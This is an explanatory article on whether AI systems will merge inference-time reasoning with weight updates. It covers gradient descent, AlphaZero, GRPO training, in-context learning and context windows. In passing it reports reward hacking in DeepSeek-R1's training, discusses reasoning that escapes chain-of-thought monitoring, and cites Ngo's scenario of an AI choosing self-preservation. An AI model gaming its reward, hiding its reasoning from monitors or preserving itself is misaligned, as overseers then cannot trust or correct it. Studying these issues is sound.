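# Will AI systems merge reasoning at inference with learning in training, and what it means for AGI forecasts

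## How training and inference are separated in today's language models

A large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a passage, and it generates text by choosing one token after another. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. During inference, which means running the trained model, those numbers stay fixed, even during a long conversation or while working on a hard problem. Researchers disagree about whether later systems will merge the two phases, and about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could match people across most kinds of work, requires such a merger.

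### Weights and the gradient step

The internal numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. A neural network passes numbers between simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit's output affects another. The weights start out random. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, cites an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. What the model has learned, such as the capital of Peru, is spread across very many weights, so it is hard to change one fact without disturbing others.

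Training consists of a huge number of small corrections. The developer takes a piece of text, runs the model to predict each next token, and measures the error with a number called the loss. For one token, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident right prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Calculus then supplies the gradient of the loss, which records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. One gradient step moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction:

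$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the step size, a small number that the developer chooses.

A toy model with a single weight of 2 predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9. With squared error as the loss, the loss is 9 and the gradient is −18. The update subtracts the gradient times a step size, here 0.01, from the weight. This moves the weight from 2 to 2.18, which raises the prediction to 6.54 and lowers the loss to about 6.05. Developers of language models use refinements of this rule, such as running averages of past gradients, and repeat the update over enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a figure of more than 10 trillion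 tokens.

After the main training run, developers usually train the model further on narrower material, using the same gradient step. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls this fine-tuning. They then stop training it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the "freeze" is easy to miss.

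### What happens at inference

Inference uses only the prediction part of this process. The network passes the input tokens through its layers, using the frozen weights, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In ordinary use, nobody supplies the correct next token for comparison, and the software computes no loss, gradient or weight update.

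The text changes from one token to the next, and so do the intermediate results that the network computes from it. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including what it has written itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", distinct from the model's training data, and lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's lesson for users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

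Models that reason at length before answering also finish with the same weights they started with. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, and Anthropic counts those tokens against the context window like any others. Each step becomes part of the input to later steps, so the model can try an approach, find a contradiction and try another. If it spends an hour finding a trick that solves a whole class of problems, and nobody saves the trick, it will start the next session without it. On some older Claude models the reasoning is lost even sooner, because Anthropic's software removes the trace from the conversation once the next turn begins. Recent models keep it by default.

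### One filing rule by two routes

Suppose a firm decides to file supplier invoices by date of payment instead of date of receipt. Its AI assistant runs on a model whose training ended before the decision. The firm could put the new rule in either of two places.

The first is the context window. If a user types a rule into the conversation, the model can follow it in its next answer. The rule takes up a little of the window, and the software sends it again on every turn with the rest of the conversation. The rule is lost when the session ends, but the assistant can save a note, which the software inserts at the start of the next session. The model has to read the note again each time. Anthropic calls such notes written memory, to distinguish them from the "parametric memory" in the weights. Both Anthropic and Transformer compare the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form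 new memories and relies on notes to himself.

The other place to store the rule is the weights. The firm, or a company it hires, writes training examples about invoices, preferably in many wordings, since a model may learn to repeat one sentence without learning to apply it. If the model initially gives "payment" a probability of 1% as the next word after "we file supplier invoices by date of", the loss on that word is about 4.6. Gradient steps raise the probability, and when it reaches 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The rule is then available in every session without being in the context window. But this requires a training run, and somebody has to check that the new version still does its other work, because training on new material can destroy older abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Any other firms that use the same weights also get this firm's filing rule.

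The change is also much easier to undo in the context than in the weights. The firm can withdraw the rule from the context by deleting a note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar comparison for harmful information, saying that an operator can remove a document the model looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from the weights.

Training can be faster than people sometimes suggest. Developers can fine-tune a model from its existing weights, so Transformer overstates the matter when it writes that updating a model requires retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material. Even a flagship model's training data can be fairly recent at release. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's training data and 3 September as the day the model entered the EU market. Four weeks is quick for a training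 run on that scale, but an employee can apply a new rule soon after hearing it.

### What "unified" can mean

The claim under study is that people learn and think in one continuous process, that current models do not, and that later systems may. The part about people is a simplification. According to Transformer, the brain divides learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly, and the neocortex, which adjusts more gradually. But both keep learning while a person works. An employee who hears a filing rule on Monday can apply it that day and still remember it in March, without needing a separate training run.

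The part about later systems is vague because "unified" can mean at least four things. The weakest is learning within a session without changing the weights, as when the assistant reads the filing rule in its context window and follows it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and current models already do it, so by this definition the merger has already happened. Others require more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines continual learning as updating a model's weights from deployment, which excludes anything that stays in the context window.

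Temporary updates change some of a model's weights while it works on a task and are discarded afterwards. The main method is test-time training, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines as changing a model's weights while it is in service, in response to the question or session at hand, with no separate training phase on prepared data. For example, an assistant might train briefly on a firm's handbook before sorting a batch of invoices, then return to its original weights when the batch is done. Unlike reading a prompt, this requires something to stand in for the correct answer, because otherwise there is no loss to reduce. The machines that serve the user must also compute gradients and hold a separate copy of any weights they change.

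Persistent updates carry over to later tasks, so a bad one can keep causing errors in invoices until somebody notices, whereas a bad temporary update affects only one batch. The system therefore needs a way to decide which changes to keep and to protect its existing abilities. It also needs fresh testing, since users no longer have the model that the developer evaluated.

Pooled updates merge the changes from many copies of a model, so what one copy learns at one firm reaches all the others. Transformer describes a single continually learning model that could pick up every job in the digital world, and something like pooling would be the way to build it. But pooling creates a new problem, because the copies learn incompatible things. One firm files by payment date and another by supplier name, and neither wants its confidential business in shared weights. Transformer also notes that if every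 piece of feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily make a model racist.

Each stronger sense requires more than the one before it, so evidence for a weaker sense does not establish a stronger one. For example, showing that test-time training raises a benchmark score does not show that anyone can safely keep the updates, let alone merge them across a million users.

This ordering is based on what happens to the weights, which is separate from how long an improvement lasts. Chen and colleagues sort the methods that work during deployment by durability. A revised answer lasts for one episode and a test-time update for one session. Changes to the harness (the prompts, tools, notes and code around the model) can accumulate indefinitely, so a saved note about invoices can easily last longer than a weight change.

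### From a sharp line to a continuum

Richard Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021) proposed that arguments about the dangers of AGI should separate claims about the training process from claims about the finished system, which Ngo called "deployment claims". Ngo describes an objective function that scores the system's behaviour during training but is not used in deployment, when people give the system commands in ordinary language. The distinction makes some older worries more precise, such as the worry that an AI will try to preserve itself. The AI might have learned self-preservation as a goal in its own right during training, or it might have some other goal and work out during deployment that staying switched on would help.

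A commenter under the post doubted that the distinction was so sharp, citing KataGo, a very strong go-playing program that continued to train while people used it. The commenter thought future agents would probably either learn online much as people do or stay static and learn to write things down. Ngo agreed that the distinction would not be sharp and that systems would keep learning throughout deployment. But Ngo still thought it was underrated, partly because early AGIs would probably become generally intelligent and acquire most of their goals before deployment. KataGo is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because a developer can train a program indefinitely and still give each player a fixed version. The commenter's second possibility, static systems that write things down, quite accurately describes the assistants of 2026, which save notes.

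*Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, another post from the same circle of researchers, splits the distinction into several properties that usually occur together. In training, the parameters change, mistakes do little harm, and the developer often keeps the system away from the real world. In deployment, the reverse is usually true. But an expensive robot can damage itself in training, and a company can fine-tune a model that is already in service. The post predicts that such exceptions will become more common and that each property will become a matter of degree. Only the first property, whether the parameters change, bears directly on whether reasoning and learning merge. A developer who lets an agent practise on live websites during training blurs the line between the two phases, but may still freeze the agent's weights on release.

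In July 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that the inherited split between inference and training was "dissolving into a continuum of update timescales". They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that help improve themselves, and in a supplementary search they found 87 on test-time training. Some of these methods fine-tune a model on a single query. Others turn reasoning traces, which systems normally discard, into small lasting memories, or give the model a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience from the context into the weights.

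This seems right as a description of the research. It is a rough measure of how fast the field is moving, because Chen and colleagues ran the supplementary search to add topics that their first search had under-covered, and they acknowledge that it favours recent papers. The products people use could also keep training and inference strictly separate, even if the methods in the literature form a continuum.

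### What the leading deployed models do

Training and inference still seem clearly separated in AI products. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale, and that developers updated deployed models in discrete, controlled phases. Documentation for the leading models of late 2026 is consistent with this, though some of it is much more direct than the rest.

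Anthropic gives the most direct account. According to its lesson for users, everything Claude knows about the world either went into the model during training or is part of the current context. This rules out a third store of knowledge that builds up during use. Anthropic's documentation covering Claude Fable 5.2 makes the same division between training data and working memory. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card (the developer's report on its capabilities and safety), Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of training and those in earlier cards.

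For OpenAI's models the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's training summary applies to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which presumably includes GPT-6.2, although the summary does not name it. OpenAI reports that it did not train the model on users' interactions with that model, but that it did use data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. OpenAI does not state outright in the summary that the weights freeze. Using conversations from many users in one training run might be considered a slow form of pooling, but the company is pooling data, and a user who corrects the assistant today gets no benefit until a later model comes out.

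Gemini 4 is the least certain of the three. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its technical summaries, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon updated on 13 October 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 for that earlier model. Gemini 4's weights are probably frozen, given how the industry works, but neither page establishes this. Transformer reports that Google lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a base model that stays fixed. The customer orders this training as a job, and it does not happen while the model answers.

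The Google DeepMind index also lists cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. If those dates roughly track releases, a new version came out about every three weeks, and a company that releases versions that often gets some of the benefit of continual learning without changing a model in use.

None of these documents describes a leading model whose weights change as people use it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (27 November 2026) still treated "trained and then frozen" as the normal condition of language models. He was introducing a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights, and quoted a line calling the separation between training and inference "a limit of our tools". Large companies may run different systems internally. Chen and colleagues point out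 that outsiders can observe industrial practice only through what the laboratories choose to publish, and that this hides the most advanced work in particular.

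## How reasoning models learn from their own reasoning before release

The leading models' weights stay fixed in use, but during training the models already learn from their own reasoning. A developer has a model reason through a problem, checks the result, and adjusts the weights to improve later attempts. This loop can run millions of times, and it stops at release. The clearest example predates today's reasoning models and comes from board games, where a program reasons by looking ahead through possible moves and can count exactly how much it searched.

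### AlphaZero and expert iteration

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go with no human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$ that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Both come from a single pass through the network, like a strong player's first impression.

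Before each move, AlphaZero checks that first impression with a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that the network gave a high probability, that have led to good positions so far and that have had few visits, so the search starts with the most probable moves and shifts to others if those turn out badly. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because it accounts for what happens several moves later.

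The program plays whole games against itself this way and records each final result, $z$. It then adjusts the network's weights $w$ by gradient descent to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|w\|^2$$

The squared term penalises the network for predicting the winner incorrectly. The middle term penalises it for giving low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The last term, with a small constant $c$, discourages very large weights.

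Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search uses 160 of its 800 simulations on the first move, 600 on the second and 40 on the third, because the second move wins a piece four moves later. The search probabilities are then 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05, and the middle term of the loss is about 1.12. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.69, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. If the network also put the value at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the squared term adds 0.81. A gradient step therefore moves the network towards the second move and a higher value for the position. In the next similar position, the search starts from the better move and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

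Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same idea and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. They tested both halves of the loop on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. After training on 400,000 positions that the search had analysed with 10,000 simulations each, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search. So one quick pass through the network could replace 10,000 simulations. When a trained network guided the search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

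A smaller result from the same experiments helps explain why AlphaZero's loss uses visit shares. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict only the move the search chose, and another to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. Both networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was roughly 50 points stronger on Elo, the rating system used in chess. Visit shares contain more of the search's reasoning than the chosen move alone, including which rejected moves were nearly as good.

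AlphaZero's loop was also close to continuous. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tested each new version of the network against the best earlier one and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of the games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test and kept updating one network, which generated the next games with its latest weights. The risk was small because a bad update would only produce a few poor practice games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

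In those games AlphaZero still searched for a minute per move at about 80,000 positions a second, or several million positions per move, and it played better with more time. But it did not use what it found to update the network. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this limitation more generally. Search can plan strong moves from one position, but what it learns does not carry over to other positions without training.

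### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Language models reason in text, which has far too many possible continuations to search the way a chess program searches moves. Instead, developers usually let the model write several complete reasoning traces and reward the ones that end in a correct answer. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where "verifiable" means that a program can check the answer.

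OpenAI brought the approach to public attention in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an internal project called RLSlow had produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. OpenAI published graphs showing that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more reasoning per question, but it did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the model.

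DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows.

The model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and write four reasoning traces. Two of them add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answer 53. The third corrects for the numbers that appear in both lists but miscounts them and answers 48. The fourth subtracts the six multiples of 15 and answers 47, which is right. Without checking the reasoning, a program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

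GRPO then computes each trace's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group. For trace $i$ in a group of $G$, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. The correct trace therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong trace has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding.

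The last step changes the weights. *DeepSeekMath* gives the gradient, and without a correction term its core is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_w(o_{i,t})$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is the token at place $t$ in trace $i$, $|o_i|$ is the length of the trace, and $\pi_w(o_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gave to that token in its context. This is very close to ordinary training on text, which also raises the log-probability of each token. The difference is that the text comes from the model itself and the advantage sets the size and direction of each push. In the example, the update makes every token of the correct trace more likely, including the step that subtracts the multiples of 15, and makes the tokens of the three wrong traces less likely. The full method also limits how much the probabilities can change in one update and penalises the model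 for moving too far from a reference copy.

Under this formula, a rare success is strongly reinforced. If one trace in sixteen is right, its advantage is about 3.87. If all the traces are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a training setup that keeps only the samples with a nonzero advantage and updates the model only once it has enough of them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the usual version of the reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches. A blunder in a trace that happens to end correctly is therefore reinforced as much as the good steps around it, though over many questions the effect of these blunders should mostly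 average out.

### What DeepSeek's experiment showed

DeepSeek first applied this method to a base model, meaning one that had only learned to predict text, without showing it any worked examples of good reasoning. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 traces for each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million traces over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek rewarded it mainly for correct answers, but also for putting its reasoning between the right markers. For programming questions, the checker ran the code against test cases.

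On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became more common at one point in training. DeepSeek had not asked for these behaviours, but longer and more careful traces were more often correct, so the updates made them more likely. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum trace length at step 8,200.

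Reinforcement learning built on abilities the base model already had. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. If the base model had never solved a problem, GRPO would have had nothing to reward.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes training on worked examples before RLVR as common practice. Training on DeepSeek's examples lowered performance at first. An intermediate version scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Further reinforcement learning brought the score back up, and the final R1 reached 79.8%.

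AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of a search, so over time it can do in one pass what once took hundreds of simulations. R1-Zero instead learns to write better and, in practice, longer traces, so training makes it reason more at inference. In the later stages, DeepSeek did add something closer to expert iteration. It had the model write many answers, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on them. It also used the large model's traces to train smaller models, but these too learned to write out the reasoning rather than skip it.

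### Trading training compute for inference compute

If training and reasoning can partly replace each other, we should be able to measure how much of one makes up for a given reduction in the other. Andy Jones did so in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes to play Hex. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute, until it was barely searching at all. Increasing search tenfold had roughly the same effect as increasing training sevenfold.

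In 2023, the research group Epoch AI extended the question to other techniques, including sampling many answers from a language model. It found the same trade-off, which went furthest where answers were easy to check. For example, a hundred attempts at a program are useful if a test suite can pick out the one that works, but much less useful if a person has to read them all. Inc. Russia reports a similar finding from OpenAI's research, that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning, though it uses more computation per question.

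In February 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord considered what would follow if AI companies relied heavily on this trade-off. He estimated that ten times as much inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), and suggested five as a rule of thumb. His estimate is surprisingly close to the figure from Hex, given how different the systems are. Neither figure should be extrapolated far, however. Ord noted that many ways of using inference compute reach a point where adding more hardly helps.

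A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later question, but it pays for reasoning each time somebody asks. Running an existing model for a week may therefore be much cheaper than training a better one to answer a single very hard question, while training is the better investment for a billion routine questions. Ord pointed out that if the first human-level systems depended on large amounts of inference, they might cost more to run than a human worker costs to employ. Part of this expense arises because the model's weights are frozen, so it cannot retain what it worked out yesterday and the company has to pay for the same reasoning again.

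Ord also described how a company could use inference compute in training. The company would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. This applies AlphaZero's training loop to language. Ord thought it could possibly produce very rapid progress, but that it might also stall early or work only in fields like mathematics.

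Later data only partly support Ord's starting point, that pretraining models much larger than GPT-4 seemed to be yielding only modest gains. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' average pretraining loss per token, also called log-perplexity, on text and code held out from training. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite coming almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, much as Ord had expected.

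The loss then began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. One internal model began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly due to how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. If the graph is roughly right, the shift from pretraining to inference lasted a few years, and companies now scale both. This does not show that Ord's loop caused the recovery. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only in part.

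### Reasoning without a written trace

Better pretraining also seems to reduce how much a model needs to write down. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without a written trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong author draganover (2026), collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between low perplexity and this ability.

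*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on problems that it had to answer without writing any steps. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks of a length that would most likely take a person 15 to 40 minutes, but could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had made a median forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

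Training may absorb work that earlier models had to do in writing. An older model might need to list the multiples of 3, 5 and 15 before it could count them, while a newer one can produce 47 at once. AlphaZero's network absorbed work in this way as it learned to predict the search. But part of the gain may come from the model's architecture. draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a model may still work through the steps at inference without writing them down, in which case the reasoning has moved into the network's calculations but has not become knowledge. The correlation with perplexity does not distinguish very well between these two explanations.

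Board games also suggest that this absorption has limits. Ord reports that after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of about 3,055 without search, roughly the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. By then, further training could hardly improve the network's predictions of the search results, yet search still added more than 2,000 points, enough to win practically every game. Better weights will probably also let language models solve today's hard problems without written reasoning, though such reasoning will probably remain valuable on harder ones.

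### Where the loop works, and where it stops

Models trained this way should be strongest at tasks where attempts are easy to repeat and check, and the reported results largely fit this expectation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Those attempts are easy to check because an attack either works or fails. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 improved little at software engineering because each evaluation took a long time, which made millions of attempts impractical. DeepSeek considered this an engineering problem and planned to run the evaluations in parallel with training.

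Training on writing was harder, because no program can reliably check whether an essay is good. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using a second model, trained on preferences between answers, to supply the reward. With enough training, the first model learned to get high scores without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Some skill learned on checkable problems carries over to other kinds. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites one study in which RLVR on mathematics transferred to other fields better than fine-tuning did, and another in which the transfer was uneven and rarer tasks needed their own training data. Much of the dispute over learning on the job is about whether models can practise enough of ordinary work before release.

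Much of what a model needs to learn from its own reasoning is still available after release. A product can have the model write several traces for one question and return the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Those traces could serve as the group of attempts that GRPO needs, but learning from them would also take a reliable reward and a gradient step. Some researchers now add both, running reinforcement learning on a single problem while the model is in use. Usually, though, the software returns the answer without updating the weights, so the model retains nothing it worked out.

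## Learning inside the context window and from written notes

In-context learning can work from examples as well as from stated rules. If a user shows an assistant four invoices and the folder each one belongs in, the assistant will often file the fifth correctly. The weights don't change, so the improvement must come from what the network computes as it reads the examples, and in one simple case that computation is a gradient step.

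### A gradient step without a weight change

Most language models are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token by taking their dot product, multiplying the corresponding entries and adding the results. The layer then adds up the values, giving more weight to tokens with larger dot products.

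In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues connected this lookup to training. In their setting, the context contains some worked examples, each with an input $x_i$ (a list of numbers) and an answer $y_i$. The network then has to predict the answer for a new input, $x_q$. A conventional program would look for weights $w$ that make $w \cdot x_i$ close to $y_i$ for every example, and would measure its error with a squared loss:

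$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If the program starts with all its weights at zero, every prediction is zero and the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the new input is

$$w \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The prediction is the step size times a sum of the known answers, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the new input. An attention layer computes the same sum, without computing $w$ explicitly, if the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the values are the answers $y_i$ and the query is $x_q$.

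Suppose the first example has input (1, 0) and answer 2, the second has input (0, 1) and answer 3, and the new input is (1, 1). The dot product of each example with the new input is 1. With a step size of 1, the prediction is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. Gradient descent would get there by moving the weights from (0, 0) to (2, 3), which fits both examples exactly. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so they would need a step size of 2 to get the same answer.)

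One step is not always enough. If the first example appeared twice in the context, the sum would count it twice and the first weight would be 4 instead of 2. Taking several smaller steps would fix this, and a stack of attention layers can perform one step per layer.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would find this solution by training small attention-only networks on random problems of this kind, mostly with ten examples each. A trained single layer had nearly the same weights as the one they built by hand, apart from a rescaling, and it performed as well as gradient descent on inputs outside the range it was trained on. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Training the network is the outer loop, which produces fixed weights that contain a learning procedure. Running that procedure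 on the examples in the context is the inner loop.

The derivation requires linear attention, which uses the dot products unchanged. Standard transformers first apply a function called softmax, which turns the dot products into positive shares that add up to one. In the example above, each share would be a half, and the layer would return 2.5, the average of the known answers. Networks with softmax still behaved much like gradient descent after small modifications, though the match was less close than with linear attention.

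The other limits seem more important. The experiments used small networks and simple regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of a complex process. The result shows that frozen weights can carry out a real learning algorithm, but not that a large language model runs gradient descent when it follows an instruction such as "file by date of payment". What the algorithm learns exists only in the network's intermediate results, so it disappears with the context.

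### Longer windows

The simplest way to make this kind of learning last longer is to make the window longer. A transformer normally stores the key and value of every token in the context (the KV cache) and compares each new token with all of them. The cache therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of that length. Some newer designs replace the cache with a small set of weights that change as the model reads.

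When Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, Epoch AI estimated that context length was growing 30-fold a year, and worked out how much work experience would fit in a context window. If an agent records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image, a million tokens cover about half an hour, ten million cover about six hours, and ten billion cover eight months. Text is much more compact. Epoch AI estimates that a person at work reads and thinks the equivalent of roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

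This makes long context one possible route to continual learning, although researchers dispute whether a model could learn a job from context alone. A model with months of work in its window could look back at its corrected mistakes and avoid repeating them. One objection is that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words, so a written summary would lose it. Epoch AI replies that a much larger window reduces the need to summarise, and that a model could use idle time to draw connections between recent experiences. Developers might also store the knowledge as a trained KV cache, which can hold more detail than text.

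The largest context windows do not seem to have kept up with the trend of 30-fold growth per year. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the same in late 2026. At the trend's rate, a million-token window would have grown to about 30 million tokens after a year.

Cost is probably one reason. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. Long runs also slow down research. If an agent must work for three weeks before researchers can tell whether a new method helped, they can try only a few methods a year in sequence, however many they run in parallel.

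### Retrieval, notes and compaction

The alternative is to keep most of the history outside the window and bring back only part of it. With retrieval, software stores documents or records of past sessions and inserts the ones that look most relevant to the current task. With memory files, the model writes notes for itself and reads them later. With compaction, the model summarises its own history when the context reaches a set length and continues from the summary, so a session can outgrow the window.

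Each of these methods can lose something. After 400 invoices, a summary might keep the rule about payment dates but drop the fact that one supplier writes the month before the day. The assistant would then misfile that supplier's invoices, with no sign that it once had the information. Retrieval keeps the fact in storage, but the fact helps only if the software fetches it at the right time.

A model can also damage good notes by rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared notes that a model revised as experience arrived with notes it wrote from the whole batch at once. Scores were 17 to 38 points lower with the continually revised notes.

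Letting a model manage its own context can work better than plain summaries. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested this using Qwen3.6-27B with only 32,000 tokens of context. On one set of programming tasks, the approach scored 73.7%, against 67.0% for the kind of summarisation used in OpenAI's Codex. On another set, the two methods tied, but the model that managed its own context needed less computation.

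### How a long context can hurt

A model may not use everything in its window well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that performance can depend strongly on where the relevant information appears in the input. Epoch AI describes models that ran a simulated vending-machine business sensibly for a while and then lost large sums, well before their windows were full. In long chats, models can also keep returning to earlier mistakes so much that users prefer to start a new chat.

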